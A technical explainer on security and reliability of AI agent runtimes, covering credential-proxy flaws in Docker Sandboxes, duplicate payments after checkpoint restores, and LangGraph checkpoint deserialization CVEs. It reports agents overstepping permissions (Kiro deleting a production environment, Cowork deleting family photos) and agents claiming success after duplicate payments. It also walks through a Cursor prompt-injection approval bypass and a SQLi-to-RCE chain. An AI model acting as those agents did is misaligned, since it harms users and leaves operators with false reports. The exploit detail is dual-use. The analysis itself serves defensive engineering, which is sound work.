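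Docker takes a similar approach to SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and push code. As @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* reports from Docker's blog, the key file stays on the host, and a program there completes logins for code in the sandbox. SSH connections also need a network rule that names an address and port, which limits where that code can use the key.

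Keys can still enter the sandbox by other routes. Docker (2026) lists two that it closed in release notes from July and August. SSH sessions into a sandbox had forwarded environment variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the developer's machine, and sessions from Anthropic's desktop app had exposed the app's login tokens. Logins for image registries may be a deliberate exception to keeping keys outside. According to NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, a copy of earlier release notes, Docker Sandboxes writes a configuration file into the sandbox to allow downloads of private images. Such a file normally contains the login or a way to obtain it.

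### Two sandboxes that held the key

Two cases from 2026 show what happens without a proxy. The sandbox provider Daytona explains in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that when developers logged in to a sandbox with Daytona's tools, a process inside kept their API credential in memory. Daytona's default image let any user become an administrator without a password. Anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could therefore read the credential and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. Daytona patched the flaw on 9 April, the day a researcher reported it.

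The other case involved Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. Amazon's development kit included a helper that installed packages by name, and the security firm BeyondTrust found that a crafted name could make the helper run a command in the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the researchers then read temporary AWS credentials. BeyondTrust got past Amazon's first fix with a different kind of package name.

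The attack did not break Firecracker's isolation. It worked only if the developer had attached an AWS role (a set of permissions) to the sandbox, and the possible damage depended on those permissions. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code does not need AWS. This is simpler than hiding a credential and also prevents misuse.

### How a changed kit could redirect a key

Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs discovered a flaw that could make Docker's own proxy send keys to an attacker. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, an agent kit that a developer had approved once could use the flaw to send out the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key.

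A kit is a package that sets up an agent in Docker Sandboxes. It can install software, list the network addresses the agent needs and declare which credentials the proxy should add. Third parties can publish and update kits.

Suppose a developer approves a third-party kit that uses Anthropic's API, and Docker records api.anthropic.com as the address that may receive the key. An attacker later takes over the publisher's account and releases an update that names a different server. When the kit next runs, Docker should compare the new address with the recorded one, but IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that it checked only whether the developer had approved the service. Because the developer had approved Anthropic, the proxy would send the real key to the attacker's server without asking again.

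The network policy might not have blocked the connection either. Collabnix's *Network Control and Proxy-Managed Credentials*, a community workshop, explains that the addresses in a kit extend the base policy by default. An update to the kit could therefore allow the connection to the attacker's server as well as redirect the key.

The attack sent the user's key to an unapproved address. It did not require an escape from the microVM, and the agent's code never held the key. The Cowork leak differed in that it sent an attacker's key to an approved address.

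The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0. Docker had released version 0.39.0 on 19 August, so the faulty code was in use for less than three and a half months. PCQuest lists 13 affected integrations: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Endor Labs rated the severity at 8.2 out of 10. The demonstration used a test Anthropic key.

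Version 0.55.0 makes kits respect the approved addresses. Docker records these addresses separately for API keys and for OAuth, where a service issues a token after the user signs in. Docker now treats an approval with no recorded address as missing.

The published findings do not confirm any widespread exploitation. This is only modest reassurance, because SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker's logs did not record when the proxy added a key to a request. A developer who checked afterwards would have found what looked like an ordinary permitted connection. Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version can check the log for unfamiliar addresses and the account for unexpected charges, but replacing the keys is safer.

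In other parts of the product, Docker had already restricted where credentials could be sent. A setting in a release candidate of version 0.33.0 dropped credentials if the developer had not approved their destinations. According to Docker's release notes (2026), the proxy stopped adding custom secrets (keys for services without a built-in integration) that had no specified destination on 3 November. Docker fixed the built-in integrations four weeks later.

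Since the same November release, built-in agents, including Claude and Codex, load from kits that Docker publishes under the tag "latest", so the kits' contents can change without the developer choosing a new version. An attacker would have to compromise Docker's publishing process to tamper with these kits, but compromising one publisher's account may be enough for a third-party kit. Docker lets publishers sign their kits and can enforce a signing policy when a kit loads. A signature helps identify the publisher, but it does not protect against a malicious publisher or an attacker who has obtained the signing key.

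### Deleting a production environment with valid access

A credential proxy can work as intended and still forward a destructive request. In mid-December 2025, an AWS engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, the dashboard where customers track their cloud spending. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) reports that Kiro had the engineer's own operator-level permissions and that Amazon did not require anyone to review an AI's production changes. Kiro deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in mainland China.

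The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputes the emphasis on AI. It replied that the event was extremely limited, that a misconfigured role caused it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Docker, which uses the story to promote Docker Sandboxes, argues that a person with the same permissions would probably have consulted a colleague first. Under either explanation, the role allowed much more than a small repair needed.

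Neither a microVM nor a credential proxy would have stopped this deletion. The production environment was outside any sandbox Kiro might have run in, and a request to delete it would have carried valid credentials to an AWS address that the task required. Other controls could have helped:

- **Narrower permissions.** A role that could update the dashboard but not delete its environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever Kiro decided to do. This is the most dependable of the four controls because it does not require anyone to notice a mistake.
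- **Approval.** Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the incident. A reviewer could have stopped the deletion if the request had shown it explicitly.
- **Delayed deletion.** If AWS had kept the environment in a recoverable state for a few days, the engineer might have restored it quickly. The dashboard could still have gone down for a short time.
- **Separate backups.** Backups protect data but do not keep a service running. They also have to be out of reach of the agent's role, or the agent can delete them too.

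A smaller incident shows the value of delayed deletion. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, using terminal commands that bypassed the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Mounting the folder in Cowork's mode that doesn't permit deletion would have protected the photos better, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing the loss in time.

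Coding agents usually act under the user's own identity, which is part of the difficulty. Docker points out that administrators then have no separate account to which they could apply tighter permissions, a stricter approval rule or a different audit trail. If the agent had its own account, its role could be limited to the dashboard, and investigators could tell its actions from the engineer's.

### Comparing the remedies

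A leaked key and a destructive agent call for different remedies.

| Remedy | If a changed kit redirects the key | If the agent tries to delete production data |
|---|---|---|
| Binding the key to approved destinations | The proxy withholds the key | No effect, because the destination is approved |
| Short-lived tokens | The attacker loses access when the token expires, unless the proxy sends a new one | No effect while the token is valid |
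| Limits on operations | The attacker can do only what the key itself permits | The service or the proxy can refuse the deletion |
| Fresh approval when the configuration changes | The developer can reject the new destination | No effect, unless deletion also requires approval |

Binding addresses the Docker flaw most directly. After the first approval, the developer doesn't need to do anything more until a destination changes.

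The benefit of short-lived tokens depends on how soon a thief uses them. To measure how quickly leaked keys are used, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round, bots first used an AWS key after a median of 51 seconds and had tried every AWS key within 15 minutes, so a one-hour token would still have worked. Bots tested the OpenAI keys too, but then left them idle for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone emptied an account in less than a day, long after a short-lived token would have expired.

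Docker Sandboxes can run a command to fetch a fresh secret, so it supports short-lived tokens. However, automatic renewal would have made the November flaw worse in one respect, because the proxy could have sent the attacker each new token for as long as the malicious kit stayed in use.

Developers can limit operations at the service or at the proxy. A service can issue a token that can't delete anything, and this limit still applies if a thief uses the token elsewhere. The proxy's rules apply only to requests that pass through it. Docker's rules for web requests can match the path and query parameters in an address, so they could permit one function of an API and refuse another. For most other connections, including those many databases use, the rules match only the address and port. A rule that lets an agent connect to a database to read it would also let the agent delete a table, so the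 database's own permissions have to block deletion.

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis also planted some OpenAI and Anthropic keys with restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to consume tokens. An agent's model key can't be restricted that far, because the agent needs it to call the model. Docker recommends a spending cap on every key the agent can reach, which at least limits the bill.

NVIDIA's testers want the user to approve every instance of an action that would break the sandbox's limits, such as a new network connection, and they reject letting one approval cover later runs. The Docker flaw supports their position, since one approval covered destinations that the developer had never seen. But asking at every run would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed. A runtime can avoid most of those prompts by asking again only when a kit changes its destinations or permissions,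 and it can show the old and new values side by side when it asks.

Approving a command has the same weakness if the command's settings can change unnoticed. In January 2026, Pillar Security disclosed such a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Hidden instructions could make Cursor's agent change `PAGER`, an environment variable that controls how Git displays its output, without asking the user. When the user then approved the harmless command `git branch`, Git ran the attacker's program. Cursor's fix requires approval for any command that its parser cannot classify.

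## How a restored agent can pay twice

A credential proxy adds the key to every payment request the agent sends, so it does not stop the agent from paying twice. Durable execution can even cause the second payment, because an agent restored to a point before it paid can send the payment again, and the restore does not reverse the first one.

### The gap between paying and recording

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob, a supplier. The transfer takes five steps:

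1. The model writes a tool call with the amount, the recipient and a reference number.
2. The runtime sends the request to the bank.
3. The bank moves the money.
4. The bank's reply reaches the runtime.
5. The runtime saves the result.

A crash before step 2 is harmless because the bank has received nothing, and so is a crash after step 5, because the resumed run reads the saved result and moves on. But if the runtime crashes between steps 3 and 5, the bank has paid, and the saved state is the same as if the request had never reached the bank.

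When a runtime restores an agent from a checkpoint, it repeats whatever came after that checkpoint. If the checkpoint was saved before step 1, the model writes the tool call again. If it was saved between steps 1 and 2, the runtime resends the old call. Actions remain at risk of being repeated until the next checkpoint, which may come only after several more actions. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, Restate, 2026) gives the example of a tool that calls an API, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a restore runs the tool from the start, repeating the API call and the email.

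Journal replay shortens the gap. Restate's *request lifecycle* describes how the server records the result of each operation in a journal as the program runs. After a crash, the server sends the journal back and the program starts again from the top. The program reuses the recorded results until it reaches an operation without one, which it executes. In the transfer, the replay returns the model's recorded tool call, finds no result for the payment and sends the payment again.

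Temporal, another durable execution engine, has the same gap. According to its *Activity Definition*, the engine guarantees that each step appears to the run as completed exactly once, but the step itself may execute several times.

The number of duplicates depends on the probability *p* that an attempt pays and then fails before the runtime records it. Assume that the runtime always retries and that the failures are independent. The first payment is certain, a second happens with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of payments per transfer is therefore:

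1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.01, the expected number of payments per transfer is about 1.0101. A company making 10,000 transfers would expect about 101 duplicate payments. At $500 each, it would overpay by about $50,500. Limiting retries barely helps, because the first retry accounts for 100 of the 101 duplicates.

An idempotency key lets the bank recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The runtime creates an identifier for the transfer, saves it before step 2 and sends it with the request. The bank stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored outcome without moving any money. The runtime can therefore resend the request until it receives a reply. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this produces exactly one payment if the service acts on each key at most once. The method requires the bank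 to support idempotency keys and the runtime to use the same key for every retry.

### When the model writes a new request

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) showed how a restore can change the key. In its example, the model makes up the transfer's unique reference number. After the payment, the agent calls a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls. Bob returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the runtime restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model writes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000.

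Bob can repeat the trick after each payment, which pushes *p* in the formula towards 1. At *p* = 0.9, the expected number of payments is ten. An auditor would have trouble spotting the fraud because each payment has its own reference number and looks legitimate.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open model. They simulated a bank that detected repeated reference numbers, and placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without a restore. Ten trials with one model and a simulated bank cannot establish how often restores cause duplicate payments. If the true rate were 75%, ten duplicates in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

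The trials also leave the cause of the second payment partly unclear. Zheng and colleagues blame the model's inconsistency. Even at its least random setting, rounding differences in the hardware can change its output, so a restored agent writes a slightly different request. But a random reference number is supposed to be new every time, so an ordinary program restored to a point before it generated the number would also produce a new one and pay twice. AWS warns that in software generally, generating a random identifier at retry time defeats the duplicate check.

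Using a model adds another difficulty, because it may change more than the reference number. It might reword the payment note, split the amount in two, or contact Bob before paying him. Having the runtime generate the reference number would fix the problem in the example but wouldn't prevent these other changes.

### A used approval that works again

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data after a legitimate request. A manager approves the deletion by issuing a single-use token, and the agent uses it. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The restored state contains the token but no record of its use, and the employee tells the agent to delete a different customer's data.

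Whether a used token works again depends on how the server checks it. A server that verified only the token's cryptographic signature accepted the used token in both trials. Two trials are enough here because a signature stays valid however often someone presents it. A server that kept a list of used tokens refused it. A token that named the customer would also have prevented the switch.

The list of used tokens has to survive the restore as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the server's database from a snapshot.

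### Which runtimes resend the same request

The payment attack described in ACRFence works only if the model generates the tool call again after a restore. If the runtime saves the original call before executing it, a retry can reuse the same amount, recipient and reference number.

Temporal records the arguments of each activity (its name for a step that does outside work), and the worker process that runs the activity collects the task from the server before starting. A retry therefore receives the same arguments. The developer still has to put the model call and the payment in separate activities. If one activity does both, a retry repeats both, and the model may choose differently.

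Restate saves each model reply in its journal and returns the saved reply during recovery. Restate's *Durable Agents* promises that tools' side effects also happen exactly once, but Restate's *durable steps* contradicts this. If the connection drops during a step, Restate starts a new attempt while the old one keeps running. Restate discards the old attempt's result, but its request still goes out. Restate therefore recommends an idempotency key for any call that is unsafe to repeat. Its add-on for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, records model replies automatically but lets the developer choose which tool calls to record.

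LangGraph, an open-source library from the company behind LangChain, can either reuse a saved tool call or ask the model for a new one when it resumes a run. It builds an agent from steps called nodes, and LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that a resumed run starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. If one node asks the model and a later node makes the payment, the checkpoint between them can preserve the tool call. If a single node does both, the resumed run asks the model again. Developers can avoid this by wrapping each operation in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves once the task is complete.

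The restart rule also applies to approvals. LangChain warns that when a person answers an approval request, the node restarts and reruns any code before the pause. A node that pays one invoice and then asks for approval to pay the next could pay the first invoice twice, even without a crash, unless the developer had made the first payment a task.

LangGraph also lets developers choose when it saves checkpoints. The safest mode writes each checkpoint before the next step begins. A faster mode writes it while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing it in a crash. The fastest mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash before then loses all progress since the last save. If someone deliberately goes back to an old checkpoint, the model calls and API requests after it run again and may return different results, according to LangChain's *use time travel*.

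A resumed run can use recorded results incorrectly if the program has changed in the meantime. Van Dongen gives the hypothetical example of a fraud check that used to score payments from 0 to 10 and now scores them from 0 to 100. A run that recorded a 10, then the most suspicious score, could resume after the update and treat the payment as safe. Restate avoids this by finishing each run on the version of the code that started it.

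### What the frameworks promise

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found none that enforced exactly-once tool calls. Users reported that CrewAI sent emails again, n8n repeated charges, and Claude Code reran tools after an approval. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools could run twice and called the problem difficult to fix. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session does not undo changes outside it.

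The survey shows that duplicates are a common complaint, but it is a poor basis for ranking the products. It counts public reports, whose number probably depends on how many people use each product, and it groups different faults together. For example, one problem listed for Cursor is that undoing one agent's work also reverses the work of others.

In August 2026, Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks directly, without a model. Simple programs performed a countable action, stopped or crashed, and resumed. The results for four of them bear on repeated work:

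| Framework | Documented behaviour | Khan's result |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A restore does not repeat completed work | It repeated completed steps that had side effects |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A resumed run reuses the results of completed tasks | This held after a pause for approval, but not after the test forcibly killed the process |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | A step runs again after waiting for an event, so earlier work in it must be safe to repeat | It behaved as documented |
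| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It provides a way to resume a run | It could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

A developer who moves a payment agent from one of these frameworks to another may therefore change how often it pays, without any warning from the software. Khan, an independent researcher, is building a repair tool and has not yet published his test code. He does not claim to know how often these faults occur in practice.

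The main change since the survey is that developers can now run a framework on top of a durable execution engine. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets LangGraph nodes run as Temporal activities, and Restate has add-ons for several of the surveyed frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google's. These engines can preserve the model's choice, but they still retry a payment if they did not record its result. The survey's central finding therefore still holds for the frameworks Khan tested, and payments made through the newer integrations still need an idempotency key.

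### Two processes, one approval

A run can also pay twice if two processes resume it at once. This can happen when a user clicks a button twice, or when a server replaces a process that seemed dead but was only slow. Khan had several processes deliver the same approval to one paused run. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. When two processes ran on separate machines, both carried it out in all 10 repetitions.

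The software correctly handled a second approval that arrived after the first process had finished. A duplicate was possible while the approved step was running, so a slow payment leaves more time for one than a fast payment does. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it runs anything. In each of 10 repetitions on each of two databases, only one process ran the approved step.

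Khan found a different fault when he returned to an earlier approval request in LangGraph and gave a new answer. LangGraph saved the new answer but never used it. If a manager goes back and changes "approve" to "reject", the run could therefore continue as if the approval still stood.

Fencing guards against a process that has been replaced but is still running. The runtime numbers each attempt and rejects messages from any attempt older than the current one. *Building a modern Durable Execution Engine from First Principles* (Ewen, Farghal and Rohrmann, 2025) explains how Restate does this at two levels, so that only one result for each step can enter the journal. Restate rejects journal entries from an old attempt at a run. It also numbers the servers that take turns managing a group of runs, so a server that has lost its role cannot add a late entry.

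But the bank does not see Restate's attempt numbers. The old process may already have sent a payment request, and Restate cannot recall that request by rejecting the process's journal entry. Restate can signal the old attempt to stop, but that prevents only work the attempt has not yet started. To prevent a second payment, both attempts have to send the bank the same idempotency key.

Restate also handles messages to the same session one at a time, according to Restate's *use cases*. This keeps two runs from corrupting the conversation, but if a user clicks "Pay" twice, a queue alone would still let both payments through, one after the other. The two clicks need a shared key so that Restate can detect that the second is a repeat.

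### Comparing the remedies

An agent could check the account before it retries a payment. Li tested this approach with LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services that can lose a reply, delay a request or process it twice. Li ran nine models through 25,930 trials and compared the agents' actions with a record of what the services had done. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the best models caused duplicates in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models.

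Checking for an existing payment didn't prevent duplicates when the first request was still on its way. The agent found no payment and sent another request, and then the first one arrived. The best models caused duplicate payments in 56% of these trials.

Li proves that checking the account cannot rule out both missed and duplicate payments, because the account looks the same whether the first request was lost or is late. To guarantee that a lost payment is completed within some time *T*, the agent must send a second request before *T*. If the first request was only late and arrives after that, the payment is duplicated. Waiting is safe only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. A restored agent is in a worse position than the agents in Li's trials, because its state may contain no record of the first attempt, in which case it has no reason to check.

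Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of trials, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry. When a program attached the keys instead, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate.

The table compares the remedies in the two situations that matter most for a restored agent.

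| Remedy | Crash before the runtime records the payment | Model changes the request after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Key based on the step's position in the run | The bank returns the first result | The bank can refuse the mismatch, but pays again if the payment has moved to another position |
| Key calculated from the request's contents | The bank returns the first result | The bank pays again |
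| Ledger of completed actions | The ledger has no result to return | It depends on how the ledger matches requests |
| Replay-or-fork rules | The log may have no result to return | The runtime returns the old result or blocks the call, if it compares the two correctly |
| Compensating action | Someone can request a refund | Someone can request a refund |

Temporal suggests building an idempotency key from the run ID and the activity ID, which stay the same when it retries a step. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. A retry just after the window closes gets a new key, while two genuine $500 payments within the window could share one. Restate's *Managing Invocations* warns that if an engineer restarts a whole run as a new one, every operation runs again under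 a new ID. Keys based on that ID also change, so a key based on the invoice number would be safer.

**Action ledger.** AWS recommends that a program look for a saved result under the action's key before it acts. If it finds one, it returns it; otherwise, it acts and saves the result. This helps when a restored agent repeats a payment that the runtime finished recording. But a crash can still happen after the payment and before the ledger entry. The runtime could write "started" before it pays, so that an unfinished entry shows that the payment may have gone through. AWS's durable execution software has a setting that stops with an error at such a step. With retries off, the software attempts the step at most once, and a person has to find out whether the payment went through. This risks a missed payment, which is often easier to correct than a duplicate.

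Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number had changed, ACRFence would replay the old result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run, called a fork. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent token.

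Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how accurately a model would make these comparisons. An attacker might word a request to fool the model. Honest requests can also be hard to judge, since a second $500 payment to Bob could be a duplicate or could cover the next month's invoice.

A compensating action such as a refund returns the money but does not erase the first charge, and Li still counts a refunded payment as a duplicate. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot really be undone. Somebody also has to notice the mistake before compensating for it, and in 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

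For a payment, the strongest protection combines a saved tool call with a key that the runtime attaches and the bank enforces. The other remedies mainly help with services that don't accept keys.

### Stopping a run that keeps coming back

Once Restate has saved a request, it guarantees to process it to completion despite failures, even if the agent has followed hidden instructions or misunderstood its task. If an operator kills the process, the server treats this as a crash and starts the run again. Journal replay can also make the mistake more persistent, because it returns the model's saved reply that followed the hidden instructions, when a model asked again might ignore them.

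Restate does pause a run after too many failed retries. A harmful run that never fails will not trigger that limit, so someone has to cancel it. Cancelling requires cooperation from the code that is running:

- **Temporal.** A running activity must regularly report that it is still working, or it cannot receive a cancellation request, as Temporal explains. Temporal's *Activity Execution* adds that an activity may ignore the request.
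- **Restate.** A cancellation takes effect the next time the program waits for a result. A payment already in progress finishes first. Calls that the run has sent without waiting for a reply, including calls scheduled for later, still go ahead.
- **LangGraph.** An orderly shutdown waits for the current steps to finish, including any retries, and saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume. A developer who needs a firm deadline has to add one.

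None of these mechanisms reverses a completed payment by default. In Restate, the developer must write the code that requests a refund. In Restate's example, that code runs even after a cancellation just before the payment, so it must also handle a payment that never happened. Airbnb's *Compensation (Saga)*, which documents the company's workflow software, describes an optional setting that undoes completed actions in reverse order, though this can also fail.

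Restate also has a "kill" command for runs that do not respond to cancellation. It stops the run without issuing refunds or doing other cleanup, and calls that the run made without waiting for a result still continue. If an agent is sending wrong payments, an operator should therefore block its access at the credential proxy or the bank before cancelling the run. This stops new payments from every process that uses the same access, including calls that the cancellation would miss. The refund code may need separate access so that the block does not stop refunds too.

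## LangGraph checkpoints as a way into the runtime

A restored agent can repeat a payment even if its checkpoint is unaltered. If an attacker has altered the checkpoint, loading it can run the attacker's code before the agent takes a step. LangGraph's maintainers published four advisories about flaws of this kind between November 2025 and June 2026.

### How loading data can run code

During a run, the agent's state is a set of Python objects in memory, such as messages, dates and developer-defined types (an invoice with an amount and a due date, for example). A database stores bytes, so LangGraph has to turn the objects into bytes to save them (serialization) and rebuild the objects from the bytes to load them (deserialization).

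Common formats such as JSON and msgpack (a compact binary format) can represent text and numbers directly, but they have no type for an object such as an invoice. To save such an object, LangGraph records the module (a file of Python code) that defines its type, the type's name and the values needed to build the object. To load it, LangGraph imports the module, looks up the name and calls whatever it finds there with the saved values.

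Python uses the same kind of call to create an object and to run a function. If the loader accepts any name, an attacker can replace the invoice type with a function that runs operating-system commands, and the loader will call it. Python's pickle format has this danger built in because pickled data is a series of instructions for rebuilding objects. Security engineers call this problem unsafe deserialization, and it is much older than AI agents.

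A malicious checkpoint can do severe damage because it is loaded by the worker process, which runs the agent loop. A tool sandbox confines the commands that the model requests, but the attacker's code runs without any request from the model and starts with the worker's own access. According to Check Point, that access on a LangGraph server can include keys for model APIs, past conversations, customer records and a connection to the company's internal network. Keeping these secrets out of the sandbox doesn't help if they are in the worker. A credential proxy on another machine would stop the attacker from copying the keys but not from using them.

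### The four advisories

| Vulnerability | Component | What the attacker needs | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 (November 2025) | JSON loading of checkpoints | A way to get chosen data into the state that the application saves | 7.4, high | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-27794 (February 2026) | Cache of step results | Write access to the cache | 6.6, medium | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
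| CVE-2026-28277 (March 2026) | msgpack loading of checkpoints | Write access to stored checkpoints, according to the maintainers | 6.8, medium | Optional strict mode in langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 (June 2026) | JSON loading of checkpoints | Write access to stored checkpoints | 6.8, medium | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

The first score uses a newer version of the CVSS severity scale than the other three, so small differences between it and the others mean little, and the attacker's starting point matters more.

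The first flaw, **CVE-2025-64439**, required no access to the database. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1527* (2026) explains that LangGraph normally saved state as msgpack but fell back to JSON if the text contained certain invalid characters. In JSON mode, the loader treated any data structured like a recipe as a recipe, even if it came from a user. An attacker had to get both an invalid character and data with that structure into the saved state. An application that saved structured input from its users, or replies from an outside service, could let in both. In the published demonstration, one run saved the data and the next run in the same conversation executed it.

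According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), the advisory appeared on 5 November 2025. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package rebuilds objects in JSON mode only if their types are on an approved list. The maintainers also deprecated saving in JSON to remove the fallback to that format.

**CVE-2026-27794** affects LangGraph's cache, which can store a node's result so that the node doesn't have to run again. If msgpack could not serialize a value, the cache could fall back to pickle. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) lists three conditions for an attack: the developer has turned on a cache, at least one node uses it, and the attacker can write to it. The last condition might hold if the cache is a file that other programs can change, or a Redis database (a store that many applications use for temporary data) with weak or no authentication. Teams may guard a cache less carefully than a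 database because its contents can be replaced, but a single altered entry in this cache could run code. Version 4.0.0 turned off the pickle fallback by default.

**CVE-2026-28277.** The March flaw was in the loader for msgpack, LangGraph's normal format, which would build an object of any Python type the data specified. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) describes an attacker who gets write access to the stored checkpoints, for instance with a leaked database password, replaces one and waits for the application to resume from it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives a severity score of 6.8, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) gives 7.2, which counts as high, assuming an attacker on any network.

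The June flaw, **CVE-2026-48775**, was again in JSON loading, which the maintainers had already restricted in version 3.0.0. LangGraph no longer needed the vulnerable feature for new checkpoints but kept it because an agent may resume from one that is months old. An attacker with write access could therefore plant a new checkpoint in the old format. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) reports that version 4.1.1 limits how the loader can rebuild objects. As a result, some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain data instead of the original objects.

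### A forged checkpoint without write access

The maintainers describe the March and June fixes as defence in depth, an extra layer in case another protection has failed. They argue that in most deployments, an attacker who can rewrite checkpoints has already caused a serious incident. They had no evidence that anyone had exploited either flaw and knew of no practical way to do so in existing deployments. They describe the cache flaw similarly, as a way for an attacker who already has access to gain more.

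This account of the risk is fair for a well-guarded system. Someone who can rewrite checkpoints could already change an agent's conversation or its pending approvals without running any code. But code running in the worker can also use cloud credentials and contact other systems, so a leaked database password could lead to a much larger breach.

Yarden Porat, a researcher at Check Point who was also the first to report the msgpack flaw to the maintainers, found a way to exploit it without write access. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined it with a flaw in the component that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a file. The attack has four steps:

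1. An application lets users search the history of a run and choose the search filter.
2. LangGraph inserts the filter's field names directly into its database query, so an attacker can add commands to the query. This is SQL injection, another old type of flaw.
3. The added commands make the database return an extra row with a forged checkpoint that nobody ever stored.
4. LangGraph loads the row like any other, and the msgpack loader runs the attacker's code.

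The maintainers' statement that an attacker must be able to change stored checkpoints was therefore too narrow. However, they had already closed Porat's route before they published the March advisory, by fixing the SQL injection flaw, CVE-2025-67644, on 10 December 2025, three weeks after Porat reported it. The attack also required an application that let users control the filter in the history search. LangChain's managed service stores checkpoints in the PostgreSQL database system and was not vulnerable.

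Porat found the same kind of injection in the Redis component, which LangChain fixed in February 2026, but demonstrated the full attack only for SQLite. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, and advises developers to keep the server off untrusted networks and put a gateway in front of it.

Fixing the injection removed the known route to the loader, but any other flaw that lets an attacker choose what the loader receives would open a new one, so there is good reason to restrict the loader even when the database seems well protected. Safe loading paths are also hard to identify. On 11 June, Porat wrote that the JSON path did not lead to code execution. Five days later, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), LangGraph's maintainers disclosed a flaw in that path that could lead to code execution.

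### One serializer behind every database

A developer who wants a LangGraph agent to survive a crash chooses where to save its checkpoints, but few would think to choose a serializer. LangGraph's components for PostgreSQL and SQLite all used JsonPlusSerializer by default, so changing databases did not avoid the loading flaws. LangChain's *Persistence* explains that its Agent Server sets up storage automatically, so some developers did not choose the database either.

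OSV's entry for the June flaw begins by describing LangGraph's SQLite component, although the serializer belongs to the package that all the storage components share. A team using PostgreSQL could read this and wrongly conclude that its application was safe.

Because the serializer was shared, developers could easily fix the first flaw by updating one package, whichever database they used, without changing their own code. Those who ran LangGraph's server package got the fix with version 0.5, which requires the patched serializer. But the release notes, which NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph checkpoint==3.0.0* reproduces, gave developers little reason to update quickly. They listed the change as a "chore", next to style corrections and support for a new version of Python.

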